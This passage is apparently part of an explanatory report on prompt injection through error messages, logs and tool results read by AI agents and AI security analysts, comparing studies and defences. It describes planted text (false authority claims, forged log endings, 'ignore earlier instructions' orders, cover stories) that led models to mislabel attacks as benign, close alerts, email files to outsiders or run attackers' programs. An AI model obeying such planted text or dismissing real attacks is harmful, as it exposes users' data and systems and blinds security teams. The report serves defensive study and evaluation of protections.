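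A company could instead keep the text and label its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (D. Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the agent framework attach these labels when a tool returns a result. The framework has to keep the labels separate from the text, or an attacker could write a false one. The paper cites a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. AIOpsShield goes further and removes the instruction.

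### What remains when the agent can only read

Harsh Shah's first recommendation is to give agents only the tools they need. A debugging agent that can only read logs cannot change permissions or run an attacker's code, whatever the logs contain.

This also matches the evidence on how well such agents work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs. A company that doesn't let agents make changes or repairs therefore gives up the uses with the weaker evidence.

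A read-only agent can still pass a false diagnosis to someone who can act on it. Larkfield could reduce that risk by requiring the agent to support each proposed repair with evidence that no customer could have written, such as the application's source code or its current settings. An engineer would need to ask for evidence of the cause as well as accurate details, because in Pasquini and colleagues' example the agent looked up the server's real version but did not show that the version had caused the errors. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that planted text can also do damage when models only summarise security logs, without proposing repairs or using tools.

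## Attack logs read by AI security analysts

Security logs are an even easier target for planted text than ordinary error logs, because they exist to record hostile requests. Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that reads these logs, and some of these teams now use a language model to sort alerts, summarise incidents and suggest responses. Unlike an agent that does damage by carrying out a planted repair, an AI security analyst may have no power to change anything, but an attacker still benefits if it reports that nothing is wrong.

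### Who writes a security log

Suppose someone tries a list of stolen passwords on Larkfield's staff login page, and the shop's monitoring software raises an alert:

```
ALERT  repeated failed logins
  page:       /staff/login
  attempts:   412 in 3 minutes
  user name:  [typed by the visitor]
  browser:    [sent by the visitor's software]
```

The last two lines come from outside, as parts of the voucher error did, and the attacker could use them to offer an innocent explanation for the rest. Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. Larkfield needs such requests as evidence, so it can't refuse to record them.

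Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, trace how the attacker's text reaches the model. Monitoring software combines log entries from many machines into alerts and sends them to the model, so the attacker's words arrive inside an alert that the company's own software produced. The paper also describes a route that bypasses the company's logs. Many companies look up suspicious addresses in shared threat databases, some of which accept reports from the public. An attacker can submit an address with a hostile description. The description stays in the database, and the software fetches it when an alert involves that address.

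Attackers may have aims other than hiding an attack. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the DEF CON hacking conference, lists decoy investigations, which waste analysts' time, and text that prevents an agent from reaching any conclusion.

### The Watchtower experiment

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on log entries that they generated from templates. Each test used 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing. They planted text in one field of each malicious entry and left the harmless ones unchanged. The model had no tools. It classified the entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

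They tried four kinds of planted text:

- **Plain order:** an instruction to ignore earlier instructions.
- **False authority:** a claim that someone senior had already approved the entry.
- **Imitation:** text that looked like the end of the log, followed by a forged verdict.
- **Disguised order:** an instruction made to look like encoded data.

They also compared four ways of setting up the model. The first had no defences and gave the model only a brief description of its role. The second put each field inside labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a fixed set of permitted answers. With four kinds of text and three tasks, there were 48 conditions in total.

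The table shows how often the two more effective kinds of text succeeded, with the average for all four kinds in the last row:

| Task and planted text | Undefended | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
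| Summary, imitation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, imitation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all tasks and all four kinds | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Plain orders never made the model classify an attack as harmless, even when the model had no defenses. Their highest success rate on any task was 15%, and disguised orders never worked.

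The averages include these failures, so they understate what a competent attacker could achieve. For false authority and imitation alone, the average falls from 50.5% for the undefended model to 23.5% with fixed answers and 22.5% with the filter. Fixed answers have the lowest overall average only because they stopped nearly all the plain orders, which an attacker would have little reason to use. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the filter and fixed answers together.

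### Why summaries were the weakest task

A model makes one decision when it classifies a log entry, but to summarise the entry it has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Pandey and Bhujang argue that planted text can influence each of these choices. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on AI log analysis, describes selecting important evidence as a typical step in summarisation. An attacker therefore doesn't need the model to judge an attack harmless, as long as the summary leaves it out.

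In one of Pandey and Bhujang's examples, a log entry contained obvious signs of SQL injection, followed by a forged ending and verdict. The model summarised it as routine traffic.

Pandey and Bhujang report that imitation never produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary. The undefended model instead omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They warn that software checking for explicit labels would miss nearly all of these failures. However, the summary in their example says the entry "has been classified as benign", which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Their scoring may have missed some labels that a simple word search would find.

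The scoring also explains part of the gap between tasks. An attack on classification succeeded only if the model chose "benign", whereas a summary could fail in several ways.

The study reports no results for attacks without planted text, so some summaries may have failed because the model summarizes poorly, not because of the planted text. The entries with disguised orders provide a rough check. None of their summaries failed, so the model could describe the same kinds of attack when the planted text had no effect. However, text that looked encoded might have made those entries more suspicious.

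Pandey and Bhujang's model read one entry at a time, but a real summary usually covers many. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models on batches of 10, 50 and 100 entries. The planted text was meant to make the summary direct readers to an attacker's email address. It succeeded in 16.1% of all 2,250 runs, but in 60.4% of runs where one of ten entries contained a plain instruction. With 50 entries, the models never followed this kind of instruction, although they received the planted entry every time.

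A large batch may therefore dilute planted text. This gives limited protection, because an analyst investigating an incident usually narrows the logs to a few relevant entries. The test also counted only summaries that followed the attacker's instruction, so a summary of 100 entries that left out the attack but didn't repeat the email address would not have been counted.

### Why fixed answers did worse than tags alone

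When the planted text falsely claimed authority, the model with tags alone classified 18 of 120 attacks (15%) as harmless. Adding fixed answers raised this to 40 (33%). The increase is about twice the study's margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The filter's rate was 22%, close enough to 15% that chance could explain the difference.

Pandey and Bhujang point out that a restriction on the answer takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. The filter weakens some claims before the model reads them. This could explain why fixed answers did worse than the filter, but not why they did worse than tags alone, which also leave the claim intact.

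The paper also suggests that forcing the model to choose between two labels made it answer "benign" more often. A model that can answer freely might mention the supposed approval and still call the entry malicious. But elsewhere the paper lists three permitted labels, including "suspicious", which would have given the model a middle option.

The numbers don't fully support the forced-choice explanation either. In every classification test, the model downgraded fewer than 8% of attacks, presumably by calling them suspicious. If fixed answers had turned all of those into "benign", the rate would have risen from 15% to at most 23%. Something else must account for the rest of the increase, perhaps a difference in how the two prompts described the task.

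Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers is still useful when another program has to process the result. This limits what the model can write, but it can give a wrong answer from the set.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Pandey and Bhujang describe their results as a snapshot of one model, and their study gives an example of how quickly such results go out of date. Their simple simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that plain orders would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real rate was zero.

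Newer models can be much harder to mislead. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of planted text in compliance documents, reports that attacks succeeded on average 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Plain orders never worked on Sonnet 5, and three other kinds of attack worked at most 5% of the time. Most of the 10.7% must therefore come from another kind of attack, probably planted false facts, which fooled GPT-4o in every trial.

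Attacks through security logs have also succeeded much more often than the Watchtower averages. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the planted text across several entries, which can evade filters that check each entry separately, still worked 76.4% of the time. The 83.4% average also includes attempts to create false alarms, extract information and take over the output, so it doesn't measure how often models overlooked an attack.

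Results from other studies differ on whether false authority generally works better than a plain order. In *LongPIBench* (2026), false authority succeeded in 98% of attempts to manipulate GPT-4.1's screening of job applicants, compared with 27% for text telling it to ignore its context. Without an attack, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted 5% of the time. But in a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), both approaches succeeded 3.4% of the time. The large gap in the Watchtower study may therefore depend on the model, the task or the exact wording.

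The most relevant test of a current model is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), from November. Canale simulated a large company's systems and had Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite decide which security alerts to close. With each alert, the models received up to 25 events behind it, some background, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data.

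Canale first added fixed instructions to fields that an attacker could write to. In the version with the most planted text, flash-lite closed one attack because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed no attacks because of the text.

Canale then had another model write cover stories for the attacks. This model received only the verdict and tried again if a story failed. The successful stories gave innocent explanations, such as routine maintenance with a ticket number, and contained no instructions to the model reading them.

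| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks closed after one cover story | 6 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| After up to four | 10 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| After up to eight | 15 of 27 | Not tested |

Cover stories doubled the number of attacks that Gemini 4 closed, from four to eight. The sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval for four successes in 24 is 7% to 36%. Gemini 4 can also give different verdicts on the same alert, so chance may account for some of the four successes. But the attacker was flash-lite, and a stronger model might have written better stories.

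A real attacker usually can't see the verdict, which makes repeated attempts less useful. But all four successes against Gemini 4 came on the first attempt and needed no feedback. Failure was also risky for the attacker, because more than 80% of all attempts led the model to call the activity malicious.

I think the Watchtower study's broad pattern applies to Gemini 4, but its percentages do not. In both studies, plain orders failed and plausible claims sometimes worked. A cover story is particularly difficult for a model that treats log fields as data, because the story is also data and the model has to decide whether it is true. Canale tested verdicts on alerts, not the accuracy of written summaries, so there is no figure for a current model to compare with the 96% failure rate for summaries.

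### Mistakes without planted text

An attacker may not need to plant anything in the logs, because AI analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks without being manipulated. When Canale sent every alert to Gemini 4, the model closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, and 12 of the 39 detected attacks had no open alert left. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared several ways of using AI to investigate 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, and each of the existing approaches missed at least 40.4% of the alerts related to the attack. Agents were more likely to dismiss a real attack when their searches returned no records, which suggests they treated missing evidence as a sign of safety.

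These errors make planted text harder to detect. If an AI analyst at Larkfield closed the login alert, the shop could not tell from the verdict alone whether the attacker's text had misled the analyst or the analyst had made an ordinary mistake.

### When a person reads the judgment

A company can have people check the model's work, but they may check less carefully once they rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Checking a model's summary also takes extra effort, because the analyst has to compare it with the original logs.

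Security staff share this concern. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied their views on language models, and participants ranked overreliance as a bigger concern than invented answers. One said their main worry had gone "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which followed an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, offers some reassurance. The assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In one, the assistant had clearly mistaken a mention of malware in the alert's documentation for evidence of malware on the computer, and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

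The analysts said, though, that in all seven cases the assistant had called harmless activity malicious. An attacker wants the model to call malicious activity harmless, and that error is harder to catch if the model can close alerts without a person reading them. The analyst may still find the attack through another alert. When Canale tried cover stories against a complete detection system, Gemini 4 wrongly closed the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but each attack had also raised an alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

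## What the cases share, where they differ and which defences held

A security model that closes an alert and a coding agent that runs a stranger's program fail in different ways, but both act on diagnostic text from an unknown author. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who wrote the text | How it reached the agent | True? | What the agent could do | What went wrong | Strength of the evidence |
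| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeWall and McKinsey's Lilli | The database, repeating the agent's own field names | Replies to web requests | Yes | Send more requests | By CodeWall's account, the agent worked out the query and reached the database | Mostly the attacker's word; McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability |
| mcp-searxng | The server's own code | Protocol errors and log notifications | Yes | Depended on the application | A search password left the server | Published advisory and fix; no reported theft |
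| CKAN MCP Server | Other machines | Tool results and protocol errors | Usually | Depended on the application | Internal addresses left the server | Published advisory and fix; no reported theft |
| Patel and Pai's false tool errors | Whoever controls the tool | Tool results | No | Read files and send email | Models tried to email a file list to an outsider | About 40 messages for each of four models |
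| Tenet Security's fake Sentry reports | Anyone with a public key | Sentry's MCP server | No | Run commands on a developer's computer | Agents ran Tenet's program | Clear route, unclear success rate |
| Hall and Engelbrecht's repository | The project's author | Output of a program the agent ran | Yes | Run commands on a developer's computer | The attacker gained control of the computer | One demonstration |
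| Shah's log entries | Any user who can cause an error | Cloud logs | No | Issue commands, which the test intercepted | Models issued the planted command in 0% to 86% of trials | Eight models, 160 trials each |
| Pasquini and colleagues' telemetry | Any visitor to the website | Logs and other telemetry | No | Recommend a repair | Agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of trials | 180 trials on two older models |
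| *Poisoning the Watchtower* | The attacker whose requests the log records | Log fields | No | Classify, summarise and advise | Summaries left out attacks | One small model from 2024 |

Accurate error messages were not always safe. One from mcp-searxng exposed a password, and one from 0DIN's project led Claude Code to give an attacker control of a computer. A filter that looked for false statements would have let both through.

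A more useful question is who could have written the text. In every injection case, an outsider chose words that reached the agent through a tool, program or log its user relied on. In the disclosure cases, nobody hostile wrote anything, so even a perfect record of who wrote the text would not have prevented the password from leaking.

The agent's permissions limited the damage a planted log entry could do. Such an entry could have made some of the models Shah tested run an attacker's code if the test had not intercepted their commands. In the Watchtower study, a planted entry could only mislead whoever read the model's answer.

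None of the nine cases documents a theft by a criminal. Those that involved real companies mostly come from security firms with something to sell. The studies that measured success rates carefully used simulated systems or intercepted the agent's actions. The evidence that these attacks can work is therefore much better than the evidence of how often anyone uses them.

Hostile text may also do more harm if it arrives early. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and some tool results contain planted instructions. In tasks with four tool calls, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. Grouping the runs by number of tool calls may exaggerate the gap, because a successful attack usually adds calls.

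### Why Codex refused some false errors and reportedly obeyed others

Codex refused every false tool error that Patel and Pai sent it. But The Next Web, a technology news site, lists Codex among the agents that ran Tenet's program after reading a fake Sentry report.

The two results may not conflict. Tenet's summary names Claude Code and Cursor as examples of agents that obeyed. The mention of Codex comes from press accounts, none of which gives a success rate for Codex alone. A single Codex agent running the program would have been enough to put Codex on the list, even if its refusal rate was high.

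If Codex did behave differently, the sources suggest several reasons, though these are inferences because nobody has run the two attacks side by side. One is that the tasks differed. Patel and Pai's Codex could search the code another way, while Tenet's agents had to resolve the false report itself.

The requested action also differed. Patel and Pai's errors contained an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address, which Codex recognised as an attempt to steal data. Tenet's report contained a recommendation to run a diagnostic program, and running programs is a normal part of a coding agent's work. Bagmar and Saraf's tests of project setup support the view that this difference mattered. Codex never installed a package recommended only in an error, but it ran a harmful setup command in 29 of 30 attempts when the command was required by the project's notes.

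Approval settings may have mattered too. Patel and Pai's Codex flagged risky commands for the user to approve. According to Hackread, a security news site, Tenet's test environments included automated cloud pipelines, where often nobody is available to approve commands. Neither Tenet's summary nor the press accounts give the Codex agents' approval settings.

### Why one instruction worked and another did not

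Shah's instruction not to carry out fixes stopped almost all planted commands on every model except Llama. But Forkast, a news site, quotes Tenet as saying its attack worked despite instructions to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet published no success rates with and without the warning, but Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. They planted instructions in web pages, files, search results, documentation and logs, then gave GPT-5.1 ordinary tasks that required reading those sources. The attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time without a defence and 96.4% of the time when the researchers told the model to ignore instructions in tool output. Putting tool output inside labelled tags and calling it untrusted made no difference.

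Warnings worked better in the Watchtower study, where similar tags made false claims of authority much less effective when the model classified log entries. But that model only had to choose a label, whereas GPT-5.1 was running commands to finish a task.

The most likely explanation, again an inference, is that agents can apply a ban on fixes more easily than a warning about untrusted text, because a planted fix looks like evidence. He et al. found that many defences stop text such as "ignore previous instructions" but give limited protection against requests that look like part of a routine workflow.

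Shah's instruction also limited the agent's task to reporting the fault, so the agent had no use for a planted repair. Tenet's developers, however, still wanted the bug fixed.

The measurements also differ, since Shah's low rates count only exact copies of the planted command. Neither Shah nor Tenet reports a direct test, in which the same model would receive the same planted text under each instruction.

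### Which problem each defence addresses

Redacting secrets from messages and returning generic errors both reduce disclosure, but neither protects against a false hint that contains no secret. Most of the other defences aim to stop an attacker's text from steering the agent, or to limit the damage if it does.

| Defence | Problem it addresses | Tests on error or log text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction and generic errors | Disclosure | Xu and Wu measured how generic errors affect recovery, but not leaks |
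| Separating error codes from advice | Injection | Xu and Wu removed advice from genuine errors, but not hostile ones |
| Marking the source of text | Injection | *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested tags on log entries |
| Replacing outsiders' text with labels | Injection | Pasquini and colleagues tested it on telemetry |
| Parsing or isolating tool results | Injection, and potentially some disclosure | None; the tests used other tool output |
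| Limiting permissions | Damage from injection or a leaked password | Shah recommends it but did not compare agents with different permissions |
| Human approval | Damage from injection | None; Anthropic tested whether people noticed dangerous commands |
| Checking proposed actions | Injection | Kashyap and colleagues included build logs among other sources |

Redaction hinders an honest agent very little, because the agent rarely needs a password to repair a call. A generic error can hinder it much more, since Xu and Wu's agents never recovered from a missing permission unless the error included a correct next step. A developer who can identify the secret should therefore remove it and keep the rest of the message. Covering every route the secret could take is difficult, as mcp-searxng's developers found when their code skipped the redaction function they had already written.

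Patel and Pai recommend separating error codes from advice, so that software can act on a fixed code and treat the rest of the message as untrusted. They also recommend two other checks on the text, one of which is to confirm that an error really came from the system. That check could expose a message forged in another service's name, but it would not have caught the fake bug reports, which Sentry really did send, or the planted log entries, which the companies' own software wrote. To catch those, a check would have to record who supplied each part of a message.

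The other is to flag action words such as "run", "send" or "delete". This would also flag a lot of legitimate advice, since almost a third of the genuine errors that Xu and Wu collected included a suggested next step. A flag could still be useful if it only made the agent look for a second source before acting.

### Parsing tool results

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start from the observation that tools often return more than an agent needs. An agent looking for an email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field where someone has planted an instruction. Their defence works as follows:

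1. Before a tool runs, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120.
2. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the agent never receives the rest.
3. Some tasks need a long passage, such as an email to summarise, so an additional check shows the text to the model and watches whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the part that prompted the call.

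Yu and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with three open models and three styles of planted instruction. The table shows results for the version that parses first, then runs the additional check. The last two columns cover the most effective attack, which presents the instruction as an important message.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | Tasks completed without an attack, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
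| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 of 97 | 47 of 97 | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 48 of 97 | 28 of 97 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b | 81 of 97 | 44 of 97 | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The defence stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen completed little more than half as many tasks as before. Even under the strongest attack, all three models completed more tasks without the defence (Qwen completed 66% without it and 47% with it), although Yu and colleagues describe its utility under attack as competitive.

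The additional check accounts for much of the loss. When Qwen only parsed the results and could see the whole conversation, it completed 70 of the 97 tasks and the average attack success rate was still below 1%. This version worked less well with the other two models. Llama completed only 25 tasks, and the strongest attack succeeded 3.6% of the time against gpt-oss-120b.

The paper's average success rates also include the no-attack condition, counted as 0%, which makes every average a quarter lower than it should be. The defended rates remain below 1% after correction, so the mistake does not affect the main result.

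Nobody has tested this defence on error text, and it may work poorly there. Larkfield's agent would expect a list of late orders but receive a message about a missing column. A strict parser would discard that message, including the correct column name it contains. The additional check could cause more trouble, because it treats text that makes the model call a tool as potentially malicious, and a good error message is supposed to make the agent call a tool again.

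Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not stop false data in the right format. If a user asks an agent to pay a doctor and a planted record contains the attacker's email address, the address passes every format check. An attacker could exploit the same gap with a false error message that recommends a plausible but wrong product code.

### Keeping raw results away from the main agent

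Wen and colleagues use a similar idea but lose much less of the agent's ability. In their system, AgentSys, the main agent also specifies the fields it wants before each call. A temporary worker agent then reads the raw result in a separate context and returns only a structured object. If the worker cannot produce one, it returns a preset error from a fixed list. For the failed Larkfield report, the exchange might look like this:

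```
Requested before the call:
  orders: list of { order number, shipping date }

Read only by the worker:
  UndefinedColumn: column "ship_date" does not exist
  HINT: ... "orders.shipped_on"
  [stack trace and database password]

Returned to the main agent:
  { "error": "MISSING_INFORMATION" }
```

The main agent loses the hint here, but the worker may be able to use it. Workers can make further tool calls, so this one could correct the column name and run the query again. Before a worker makes a call with side effects, such as sending an email, another model compares the call with the user's request. This model never reads the raw result, so planted text cannot reach it directly.

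In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with ten other defences, including these:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as untrusted | 59.9% | 45.4% | 35.2% |
| ProtectAI | Scans text for attacks | 40.6% | 24.0% | 6.8% |
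| Progent | Applies permission rules to each tool call | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| CaMeL | Plans tool calls before reading outside data | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | Isolates raw results in worker agents | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

Isolation prevented more attacks than the second model and the step that cleans suspicious results did together. With those two switched off and isolation on, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, although the agent completed fewer tasks. The success rate was 8.6% when only isolation was off.

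The separate context should also keep a leaked password out of the main agent's later steps and saved conversation. But the worker still reads the password, so the company that hosts the model receives it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field in the structured object can also carry an attacker's words.

Like the tests of the parsing defence, these tests did not focus on errors. The preset error also covers the case where the worker cannot turn a result into the requested fields, which is not quite the same as a tool failing. It is unknown how often a worker would recover from a real exception or obey a false one.

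CaMeL's results depended heavily on the benchmark. No attack succeeded against it in tests by Wen and colleagues or by He and colleagues, but 57 of 126 succeeded in Kashyap and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.1. In 15 of those 126 scenarios, the hostile instruction was part of the user's own request, which CaMeL is supposed to trust, but at least 42 successes need another explanation. Kashyap and colleagues' agent could run any shell command, and they counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

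CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks in all three studies. He et al. attribute this to planning without seeing what the tools return. The problem would probably be severe when tools return errors, since an agent cannot plan for a wrong column name before it sees the error.

### Checking what the agent is about to do

He and colleagues' defence, AttriGuard, examines the reason for an action and not the wording of the text that preceded it. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard rewrites the earlier results to weaken anything that acts as a command while keeping the information the task needs. If $\tilde{O}$ stands for these rewritten observations, the altered context is

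$$\tilde{H}_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, \tilde{O}_{1:t-1}).$$

The user's task and the agent's past actions stay the same. AttriGuard has the model generate its next action from this context, $\tilde{A}_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{H}_t)$, and compares that action with the original one. If the model produces a similar call again, the user's request probably explains it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats the original call as the likely result of planted text.

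He and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo and a second benchmark. With the defence in place, none of their fixed attacks succeeded, but the agents completed about 3% fewer tasks and used roughly twice as many tokens. They then let an automated attacker study the defence and repeatedly revise its attack text. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well against the fixed attacks.

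These tests were not about errors either, and errors pose an unusual problem for AttriGuard. When a login expires, an uncompromised agent calls the login tool only because of an instruction in the error message. AttriGuard should still allow the call if the rewritten error includes the fact that the login has expired. But the demand in CyberArk's false calculator error was also worded as a fact, that the addition needed the contents of a key file. It is unclear whether AttriGuard would remove that claim or keep it as information.

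Argus, by Kashyap and colleagues, checks actions at a lower level, in the operating system. It works out from the user's request which files the agent may change and which network addresses it may contact. It pauses any other operation that could affect something outside the agent's workspace while a separate model checks whether the operation fits the request. If it doesn't, Argus stops only that program, and the agent continues. The agent must then find a way around the failed command, so this defence also relies on the agent's ability to recover from errors.

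| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus reduced the share of completed tasks by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but on two of the four models more than a third of the attacks still worked. Several of the percentages don't match a whole number of the benchmark's 126 scenarios, so the columns may not cover the same attacks. That could shift the figures a little but would not explain GPT-5.1's 58-point fall.

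One group of attacks used logs from automated software builds and tests, so this paper comes closest of the four to testing error text. With Argus running, at least 73% of these attacks failed on each model, and all of them failed on two models. The paper does not separate attacks that Argus blocked from attacks that the model refused on its own, so it is unclear how much Argus itself helped against the log attacks.

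Argus might have interrupted the attack in 0DIN's project, because the setup script contacted an address the developer had not named. But the developer had asked Claude Code to get the project running, and setup often involves downloads, so the result would have depended on the second model's judgment. Argus also cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted operations. For example, a false error could persuade an agent to remove a security check from a file it had permission to fix.

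### Permissions and approval

Limiting an agent's permissions works even if every other defence misses the attack. Tenet's agent-jackstop applies this principle to network access. Forkast points out that the tool covers only Cursor and Claude Code, and that it limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

How much access an agent needs depends on its job. Larkfield's reporting agent only needs to read orders, so it would work just as well with read-only access. A coding agent has to run programs, and an agent that repairs cloud systems has to change those systems.

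User approval is meant to cover that remaining risk. Patel and Pai want an agent to ask the user whenever an error tells it to do something. A large share of failed calls could then trigger a prompt, and in Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. Approval would probably work better if a company allowed safe actions automatically and asked only about the few that an automatic check could not explain.

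Approval and action checks offer much less protection when a model only writes reports. He and colleagues exclude attacks that work purely through text, and Argus would not flag a misleading summary. *Poisoning the Watchtower* recommends that every harmless verdict cite the specific fields that support it. To call the activity harmless, Larkfield's security model would then have to explain the 412 failed logins in three minutes that the shop's own software recorded. A reviewer could see whether that explanation came from the lines the visitor had written.
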